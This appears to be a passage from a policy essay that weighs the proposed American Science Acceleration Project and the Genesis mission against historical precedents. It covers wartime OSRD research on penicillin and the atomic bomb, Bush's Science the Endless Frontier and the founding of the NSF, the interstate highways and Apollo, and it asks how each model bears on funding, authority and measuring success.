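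Treating one patient took about a million units. Firms made some 40 million units a month in 1942, enough for 40 people. They made 117.5 billion in June 1944, enough for more than 100,000 people, and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. The cost of a million units fell from $200 to less than $10.

Mass supply of penicillin came about three years after Florey's visit. That was very fast, but the drug had been discovered more than a decade before the American effort began, and the main obstacle was manufacturing. AI has helped drug research most clearly by finding more promising molecules, which would not have removed that obstacle.

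The chemists expected to synthesise penicillin within months but did not succeed during the war. Their work may have delayed production by fermentation, because companies hesitated to build plants that a cheap synthetic drug could make worthless. In the 1950s, other researchers used what the chemists had learned to develop semi-synthetic penicillins.

OSRD's malaria programme had a similar history. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, and this work helped produce chloroquine, which became a major treatment only after the war. The drug that protected the troops was atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. Researchers had to establish that it was safe, and General Douglas MacArthur had to make soldiers take it.

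Some OSRD trials used prisoners and people in institutions, which would be illegal or unethical today. A modern programme therefore has to give up the speed that OSRD gained from these trials.

### What OSRD left behind

Gross and Sampat have also measured OSRD's long-run effects. To study patenting, they matched OSRD's contracts with American and foreign patents, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary, *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). They compared the fields that OSRD supported heavily with the same fields abroad, and compared counties that received a lot of its money with those that received little.

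By 1970, American patenting in OSRD's main fields was more than 50 per cent higher than in Britain and France. Within the United States, patenting in the counties and fields that OSRD favoured surged during the war, fell back to its earlier level, and then grew for decades. Having twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60 to 65 per cent more local jobs in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

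These figures probably overstate what OSRD achieved by itself. The war did more damage to the British and French economies than to the American one, and OSRD chose places that were already strong. The later growth came mostly in counties with heavy prewar patenting in the same fields. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat 2022) offers preliminary evidence that the growth was self-reinforcing, as firms and researchers gathered in the same places, and did not depend on continued federal research money.

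Anyone who had counted patents in the late 1940s would have concluded that OSRD's effect had faded. ASAP could also be judged too early, because the senators' deadline is less than six years after they announced the project.

NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025) draws on all 590 of OSRD's medical contracts and on scientific publications between 1930 and 1970. In subjects with few publications before the war, OSRD's support was associated with an increase in publications of nearly 100 per cent by the early 1950s and still about 60 per cent in 1970. In established subjects, the increase peaked at about 40 per cent in 1946 and then shrank. Each category of drug that OSRD had focused on also produced one or two more new drugs a year in the 1950s than other categories did. Yet *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, by the economists Gross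 and Sampat, calls the programme's results during the war itself "mixed".

The lasting growth came in new subjects, which is some evidence against the fear that directed research must narrow science. But military doctors' needs determined those subjects. Kapoor and Narayanan worried that scientists who use AI drift towards problems with plentiful data, and a programme would have to counter that deliberately.

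### From research to bomb factories

OSRD also directed the early work on the atomic bomb. Physicists knew by 1939 that a uranium nucleus could split and release energy. A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, or plutonium, which a reactor can make from ordinary uranium. By May 1942 OSRD was studying five methods of producing these materials. Three separated uranium-235, using centrifuges, gas diffusion, or magnets. The other two made plutonium in reactors that contained graphite or heavy water.

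Nobody knew which of the five methods would work on a large scale, so the scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all of them. They had given up on centrifuges by the spring of 1943 and on heavy water soon afterwards. Physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, but their experimental reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, so the remaining problem was largely industrial.

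Bush had already begun to hand the work to the Army, which took charge of construction in 1942 and of OSRD's fission contracts on 1 May 1943. General Leslie Groves ran operations under a small committee that Bush chaired. The Department of Energy's *Vannevar Bush* compares the arrangement to a large corporation, with the committee as its board and Groves as vice-president for operations.

The Army built uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State, and a laboratory to design the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico. OSRD's fission contracts had totaled $19 million. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, which was more than a hundred times that amount and about 15 times an early estimate of $148 million.

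Few members of Congress knew what they were funding. The Secretary of War discouraged them from asking questions or visiting the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave his department effectively unlimited funding for the project. Bush stopped scientists from publishing further articles on uranium. He also barred foreign-born scientists from the government's uranium committee, although two of them, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, had urged Roosevelt to act. This exclusion complicates Rounds's use of the project to argue for welcoming foreign talent.

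Secrecy extended well beyond the bomb. At the height of the war, the patent office kept more than half of new inventions secret in some fields, and up to 90 per cent in a few. Gross found that the secrecy protected sensitive technology but also stopped companies from selling inventions and building on one another's work. ASAP's plan for shared scientific data depends on openness instead.

The Congressional Research Service compared the cost of the Manhattan Project with the costs of the Apollo program and of federal energy technology research, which expanded after the 1973 oil crisis.

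| Programme | Total cost in 2008 dollars | Fiscal years | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of national income (GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 5 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 14 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy technology, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research received the most money in total but has the weakest reputation of the three. It got less per year than the other two, and it had to produce energy that was clean, affordable and reliable, aims that sometimes conflicted. Private buyers also had to want the result, as they would with the fusion power that ASAP promises to put on the grid.

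### ASAP and the wartime model

A single test in July 1945 showed that the bomb worked. Doctors could see whether penicillin cured an infection, and officials could count the units produced each month. ASAP's goal of "ten times faster" has no agreed measure, but its narrower promises, such as a fusion plant that supplies the grid before 2030, are easy to check. The Genesis order is closer to the wartime practice of setting goals that can be checked, because it required the Energy Secretary to list at least 20 national challenges and try to demonstrate the new platform on one of them within 270 days.

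The best-known objection to copying the Manhattan Project is that the government was effectively the only customer for the bomb it developed. Mowery, Nelson and Martin made this point in *Technology policy and global warming*, and said the same of the Moon rocket. Millions of companies and households have to choose clean energy, and most of them already own equipment that works. Early versions of a new technology are often expensive and unreliable, and they improve partly because people use them. A programme that ends with a working prototype therefore leaves much of the improvement and adoption still to be done.

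For ASAP, the objection is weakest in data and computing. The government already pays for much academic research, so it can build these resources for the scientists it supports. But utilities decide whether to buy a fusion plant, and doctors and patients decide whether to use a drug. Penicillin shows that a government programme can reach private users, though it had an eager military customer and weak competition from older drugs.

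Mowery and colleagues preferred other American models, including agricultural research, which accounted for 39 per cent of federal research spending in 1940. States shared the cost and helped to set priorities, so researchers could work on local crops, soils and climates. This arrangement suits ASAP's many kinds of user better than a single project under one general. Gross and Sampat largely accept the objection to the Manhattan Project but think OSRD as a whole is a better comparison. It managed dozens of projects for several armed services and allied governments, though nearly all of these customers were fighting the same war.

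ASAP has no budget to compare with the Manhattan Project's. At its peak, the Manhattan Project used 0.4 per cent of national income, which would be about $120 billion in one year in an American economy of about $30 trillion. The agencies' $5 billion in commitments to Genesis is about 4 per cent of that.

The government also has less control over research than it had in 1945. Private companies now fund most American research and development, though not most basic research, and they own the leading AI models. Bush had to borrow companies' engineers in 1940, while ASAP would have to obtain access to the models from firms that have other customers and their own plans. OSRD's patent dispute suggests that negotiating the terms would be hard even in an emergency. The Genesis order leaves the Energy Secretary to write the rules on who will own the mission's inventions, including those from AI-directed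 experiments.

No one has authority over ASAP as a whole. Genesis has a clearer structure: the Energy Secretary runs the work inside the department, and the President's science adviser coordinates other agencies. But those agencies keep their own missions, and Congress can refuse to fund the work. On the Manhattan Project, Groves had one mission and a budget that few legislators understood. That arrangement explains some of the project's speed, but a democratic government should not want to repeat it in peacetime.

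Whether the science was ready is harder to judge. *The Science Before the War*, an essay from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank unrelated to the Manhattan Project, describes the wartime inventions as late results of research that nobody had directed towards them. The research that led to the bomb began with a botanist's puzzle about jittering pollen grains in 1827 and continued through Einstein's work on atoms and energy in 1905 to the splitting of uranium in the late 1930s. Radar depended on nineteenth-century studies of electricity and magnetism. Bush credited wartime success to a "large backlog" of earlier basic research.

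A history that works backwards from successes cannot show how much undirected research led nowhere, or how much of it a government should fund. OSRD's record supports the argument more directly. Its engineers made rapid progress with radar, whose principles scientists already understood, while the chemists trying to synthesise penicillin ran into unexpected scientific problems. OSRD also paid for fundamental physics when the bomb required it, so directed programmes can fill some gaps in basic knowledge themselves. AI makes this easier in fields like mathematics, where it now produces new basic results as well as applying old ones.

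The same question applies to each of ASAP's promises. Where scientists understand the principles and mainly lack equipment or factories, a wartime push is a reasonable model. A search for affordable superconductors may be more like the attempt to synthesise penicillin, with a clear aim but an uncertain route.

### The case for the comparison

Defenders of the Manhattan analogy can fairly argue that critics overstate how much of the project was research. Most of its money went on turning laboratory results into material for a weapon, and the government built plants before it knew which method would succeed. Waiting for proof would have saved money but taken longer. ASAP's sponsors must similarly decide whether to pay for automated laboratories, power supplies and drug factories before they know how much capacity researchers will need.

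More recently, officials explicitly modelled Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, on the Manhattan Project. They backed several vaccines at once, ran trials in parallel and paid for manufacturing capacity before the results were known. Gross and Sampat judge that it met its aims but argue that tests, treatments and hospital methods also needed the kind of coordination OSRD had provided. Warp Speed is the best evidence that the approach can work with private companies and civilian patients, at least when a government will pay for vaccines that may fail.

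War also removed delays that peacetime agencies accept. MIT's radar laboratory opened several months before its contract was final. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists were working on OSRD research. Much of this work displaced other science. The OSRD leader James Conant recalled that most work in pure science stopped until the war ended.

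Congress could copy some of the wartime office's procedures in peacetime. Agencies could review proposals in a week, let work begin under a letter of intent and renew short contracts when the results were good. Gross and Sampat suggest giving existing agencies such powers for use in a crisis, or creating a special agency that would operate only during one. ASAP's sponsors would be asking for this speed in ordinary times, when legislators are less forgiving of failed projects and of money that goes mostly to a few universities.

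## Peacetime precedents: Bush's report, the interstate highways and Apollo

### Bush's plan for peacetime science

On 17 November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush how the country could use the experience of OSRD once the war ended. Roosevelt wanted advice on publishing wartime findings, continuing medical research, aiding public and private research, and training young scientists. He died the following April, so Bush sent his report, *Science the Endless Frontier*, to President Truman in July 1945. Bush (1945) agreed that peacetime agencies could learn from OSRD, but warned against applying its methods to "the very different conditions of peace".

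Bush based his case on basic research, which seeks to understand nature without a practical goal. He called it "scientific capital" because new products and treatments draw on it, often in ways that nobody can foresee. A cure for heart disease might come from research that seems unrelated to the heart, so a government that funded only research on particular diseases would miss it. Universities did most basic research, but their research spending was falling behind. Between 1930 and 1940, annual research spending by industry and government rose from $140 million to $309 million, while spending by colleges and universities rose only from $20 million to $31 million.

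He proposed a National Research Foundation to make up the difference. It would run no laboratories and could commit money for five years or longer. Universities would keep control of their staff, methods and scope of research, a condition Bush called "of the utmost importance". His wartime office, OSRD, had done almost the opposite, setting the research problem itself and renewing contracts about every six months. Bush kept some of OSRD's procedures, including contracts without competitive bidding and a free government licence to use inventions.

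He also made an exception for drugs that scientists had already discovered. Penicillin had reached the troops quickly because the government coordinated its development, and Bush thought similar coordination could bring other new treatments to the public sooner. He therefore advised that officials could usefully direct development, but that scientists should choose their own subjects when looking for something new.

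Bush and ASAP's sponsors, Heinrich and Rounds, differ on what limits science. For Bush, the "real ceiling" was the number of trained scientists, and the war had kept about 150,000 students from earning bachelor's degrees in science and technology. He wanted public scholarships so that ability, not family money, would decide who received a scientific education. Heinrich and Rounds hope to make each scientist far more productive. They asked about education in their request for information, but training is not one of ASAP's five pillars.

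### Who should control the money

Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a bill based on Bush's plan on 19 July 1945. Congress then took nearly five years to create the agency, mainly because Bush's supporters disagreed with those of Senator Harley Kilgore, a West Virginia Democrat, about who should run it.

Bush wanted the President to appoint a board of about nine people, who would choose the director. Kilgore wanted the President to appoint the director, so that voters could hold someone responsible. Clark writes in *Building and sustaining U.S. preeminence in science and technology*, an essay for the George W. Bush Institute, that they also disagreed about patents and geography. Kilgore's allies pointed out that about 15 institutions had dominated OSRD's contracts. They wanted to spread research money across the country and restrict private patents on publicly funded inventions. Bush feared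 that spreading the money would dilute it, though his report recommended building up weaker medical schools in regions with little research.

In 1947 a Republican Congress passed a bill close to Bush's design, and Truman vetoed it. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), he supported a science foundation but objected to the one in the bill. The bill gave authority to 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year. They would elect a part-time committee of nine, which would normally choose the director. Truman could not see how a President could hold such people to account. Most members would also work for institutions eligible for the grants, which would invite suspicion of favouritism even if they were honest. Congress had also provided no new money, so the foundation could spend only what it took from other agencies.

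Truman signed a compromise bill on 10 May 1950, creating the National Science Foundation (NSF). The President appointed its full-time director and the 24 part-time members of its board. Its first budget was $225,000, according to NSF's *Important Historical Dates*. For the first full year Truman requested $14 million. The House cut this to $300,000, the Senate proposed $6.3 million, and Congress settled on $3.5 million, as Physics Today's *National Science Foundation* reported at the time. Bush had proposed starting with $33.5 million, according to R&D World.

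In the meantime, Congress increased medical research funding through the National Institutes of Health more than fiftyfold in real terms between 1946 and 1951, by Clark's account, and the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission built up their own programmes. The NSF never became the single agency for basic research that Bush had wanted. Clark credits the wider system with making the United States the leading scientific power, and notes that between 1950 and 2010 its scientists won more than twice as many Nobel Prizes per head as Europe's. The United States also gained its lead because many of Europe's best physicists had fled there and the war had left European universities much poorer.

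Judged by the five questions, Bush's model is a poor fit for a project with a 2030 deadline. Its results have no fixed date, and nobody can say in advance who will use them. It does produce the scientific knowledge that a later directed programme needs at the start. Congress funds it year by year, so support depends on legislators who may leave office before the benefits appear. The long dispute over authority is also a warning for ASAP, since the two senators have not chosen a body to run it. Bush's and Kilgore's supporters agreed that the government should pay for science, but they took almost as long to settle the terms as ASAP has for the whole effort.

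### A White House successor to Bush

President Trump deliberately followed Roosevelt's example in his letter of 26 March 2025 to Michael Kratsios, his science adviser. He gave Kratsios three questions, praised the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and credited Bush with laying the groundwork for the country's research system. The letter draws on two different traditions, since the Manhattan Project and Apollo gave scientists a target, while Bush wanted to let them choose what to research.

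Kratsios replied in July 2026 with the White House's *Science A New Golden Age*, which he presented as a renewal of Bush's work. He mainly criticizes the "linear model", in which basic research leads to applied research and then to products. He argues that knowledge now moves in both directions, with engineering problems exposing gaps in theory and better theory opening new possibilities for engineering. He also points out that companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development. The federal share of funding for basic research has fallen from over 70 per cent in the 1960s to 40 per cent.

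The criticism applies more to the institutions that came after Bush than to Bush himself. His report described much government research as falling between basic and applied, and he wanted the new foundation to look for better ways to move results into industry. But he expected universities to supply most of the new knowledge, and an agency organised on that assumption could overlook company laboratories and independent institutes.

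Kratsios gives several signs that research has become less productive. One is that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about eightyfold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years. These two figures do not quite match, because at that rate an eightyfold fall would take about 57 years and be reached by about 2007. The comparison is therefore little evidence of what has happened since then.

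His remedies overlap with ASAP's on datasets, automated laboratories and faster regulation. The administration has already acted on regulation. The Food and Drug Administration no longer requires two clinical trials by default, and will accept one that is large enough to give a clear answer, together with confirmatory evidence. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials. Dropping the second trial can save time and money, but regulators then rely on the confirmatory evidence to catch the false positives that a second trial would have exposed, a trade-off ASAP's sponsors would also face.

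Kratsios has more to propose than the senators on how agencies should choose what to fund. He suggests:

- "golden tickets", which let one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel dislikes
- quick decisions on small grants, and longer grants for exceptional researchers
- teams of full-time scientists and engineers who work on one obstacle for a limited period
- units inside the science agencies that run controlled experiments on grant-making itself

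The last idea would help with ASAP's unsolved measurement problem. An agency could randomly assign similar proposals to two kinds of review and compare the results. That comparison would be better evidence than a national count of papers or patents, though the agency would still have to wait years for the most important results.

Kratsios departs from Bush in other respects. He wants the government to favour individual scientists over "legacy institutions" and set clearer national goals, whereas Bush trusted universities to run their own research. Bush's first principle was stable funding. When the White House asked for advice on accelerating science in late 2025, many of the scientific societies and universities that published their answers also wanted stable funding (McKenzie 2026, *Science Community Weighs in on Federal Plans to Accelerate US Innovation*). Federal research spending is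 expected to fall in 2027, which makes it hard to claim continuity with Bush on this point.

Kratsios shares one doubt with ASAP's critics. He writes that AI may help every scientist who adopts it without helping science as a whole, because it makes papers and grant applications easy to produce while checking them still takes a lot of work. He proposes to judge success by whether researchers can say in ten years that they are free to pursue questions they could not pursue before. Bush would probably have liked that test, but it is even harder to apply than "ten times faster".

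### The interstate highways

The interstates are the sponsors' model for ASAP. Congress called for a national network of up to 40,000 miles in 1944, and federal and state officials had chosen most of the routes by 1947. Little construction followed, because the states had to pay for most of it from ordinary road budgets. In 1955 President Eisenhower's advisers proposed borrowing to pay for the work. Congress rejected that plan, and the House also defeated an alternative based on higher taxes.

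The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 authorised about $25 billion over 13 years for a 41,000-mile interstate system, with the federal government paying 90 per cent of the cost and the states the rest. It raised the federal fuel tax from two cents a gallon to three and put the revenue, with other taxes on road users, into a Highway Trust Fund reserved for roads. The states built and owned the highways to common design standards. American Affairs' *Build Like Ike* attributes the system's form to the mass-produced car, Cold War defence needs and compromises among interest groups. The division of work between the federal government and the states was one such compromise.

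Congress expected the states to finish around 1969, but the last major section of the original plan, through Glenwood Canyon in Colorado, opened in 1992, and a few gaps remained after that. The final official estimate of the cost, made in 1991, was $128.9 billion, of which the federal government paid $114.3 billion. Inflation explains much of the increase, but Congress also added mileage, and engineers had to meet higher safety and environmental standards. The dedicated fund kept construction going through the delay, and work might have stopped halfway if supporters had needed to argue for the money each year.

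Interstate construction displaced more than 475,000 households, with over a million people, by the federal government's later count. Planners often ran urban routes through poor and Black neighbourhoods, such as Overtown in Miami and Rondo in St Paul, where land was cheap and residents had little political power. Protesters stopped some routes, beginning in San Francisco in 1959, but Congress did not guarantee consistent relocation help on federal projects until 1970. TRIP's *America's Interstate Highway System at 70* (2026) includes among the system's present needs changes to urban segments to remedy economic and social disruption.

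The interstates look like a good precedent for shared infrastructure on most of the five questions. Progress was easy to measure in miles open to traffic. Drivers were already crowding the existing roads, and engineers knew how to build better ones. Authority was divided, but each side had a defined job. ASAP also has willing users, at least among researchers for its data and computing.

The comparison with ASAP fails on funding. The 1956 highway authorisation averaged just over $1.9 billion a year, or about 0.4 per cent of that year's national income, about the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. ASAP has no budget or source of revenue.

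There is also no obvious equivalent of the fuel tax. Drivers could pay for the roads they used with their own money, but a charge on university scientists would mostly return federal grants to the government. Companies are a more promising source. Kratsios suggests in the White House report that fees from industrial users could help national laboratories expand. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed a tax on universities' patent revenue, which universities strongly opposed, according to McKenzie. Either source would probably raise far less than a highway programme needs, and fees could give paying companies priority over scientists with less money.

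ASAP has no agreed map either. Its pillars are categories that do not show legislators which laboratory, data centre or archive would open in which state. The interstate map gave most members of Congress something to vote for. The senators could turn the replies to their question about infrastructure into a list of sites and costs. The Homestake bill's collection sites are a small version of this, although the Energy Secretary would choose them after the bill passed. Common rules for scientific data could serve the same purpose as the highway design standards, by letting one laboratory use another's datasets.

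Operating costs may matter most. A road lasts for decades, yet TRIP, a transport research group, reports that the interstates need $57 billion a year over the next 20 years, compared with $23 billion spent in 2018. Computers go out of date in a few years, so a national computing system would need repeated purchases, as well as electricity and staff. It would also need land and power lines, and the interstates' history is a reason to let affected communities object before officials settle on sites, even if that slows the work.

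Finally, traffic is a better measure of success for highways than use would be for ASAP, because a computing network can be busy all day and produce few discoveries.

### Apollo

Rounds's other comparison was to the Moon landing. On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had put the first person in orbit six weeks earlier, and Kennedy wanted a contest that the United States could win. He warned that the cost would be heavy and that it would be better not to start than to stop halfway.

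NASA, the civilian space agency founded in 1958, had clear authority over Apollo. It set the design and managed the contractors, and most of the money went to private companies. Much of the engineering did not yet exist. When Kennedy spoke, NASA had less than 20 minutes of experience with human spaceflight and had not chosen how to reach the Moon. In 1962 it decided to send a small landing craft down from a larger ship in lunar orbit. But the basic physics was well understood, as it had been for radar, so engineers could divide the remaining problem into parts and test each one.

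In a recorded meeting in November 1962, NASA's head, James Webb, argued for American leadership in space as a whole, including the science. Kennedy replied that the moon landing had to come first and that he was otherwise not very interested in space. ASAP's aim is much closer to Webb's because it covers every field of science. No president or senator has said which of its results should take priority when money runs short.

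All of NASA, including its launch sites, research centres and other missions, took about 4.4 per cent of the federal budget in 1966, twice Apollo's own peak share. The public was less united behind the Moon programme than later memories suggest. Polls through most of the 1960s found that a majority of Americans did not think it was worth the cost, except around the time of the landing. Some prominent scientists objected that robots could do more science for less money.

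NASA's annual spending began to fall well before anyone reached the Moon, dropping by more than a quarter between 1966 and 1969 as the big development contracts ended and the Vietnam War and domestic programmes competed for money. Astronauts landed on 20 July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline. NASA then cancelled three planned missions in 1970, and the last Apollo landing took place in December 1972. The goal of a Moon landing had protected the programme until it was met, and afterwards supporters had to find a new reason to fund it. The interstates, by contrast, kept their revenue and users for decades after each section opened.

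American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025, which the White House says exceeds the combined cost of Apollo and the Manhattan Project after inflation. ASAP could therefore draw on far more private capacity than NASA had, but only on terms set by the companies that own it, whereas NASA could tell its contractors what to build.

Kennedy's goal also left almost no room for argument about whether NASA had succeeded. Hundreds of millions of people watched the landing on television, and rival governments could track the flight. ASAP's goal of "ten times faster" would be harder to judge, and only its narrower promises, such as fusion power on the grid, would be as clear as the Moon landing.

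A programme can meet such a target without improving science in general. The Human Genome Project came closer to doing both. It began in 1990 with one defined goal, a complete reference copy of human DNA, and its scientists released their data immediately for anyone to use. The White House credits the $3.8 billion federal investment with $796 billion in economic activity. That figure includes much business that might have happened anyway, but the data became shared infrastructure for biology. Many leading biologists had opposed the project in the late 1980s because they thought individual grants would be a better use of the money.

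ASAP could follow this example through the "grand challenge" problems that the Offices of Senators Heinrich and Rounds asked for. A good challenge would produce data or equipment that other scientists could use, even if the team missed its deadline.
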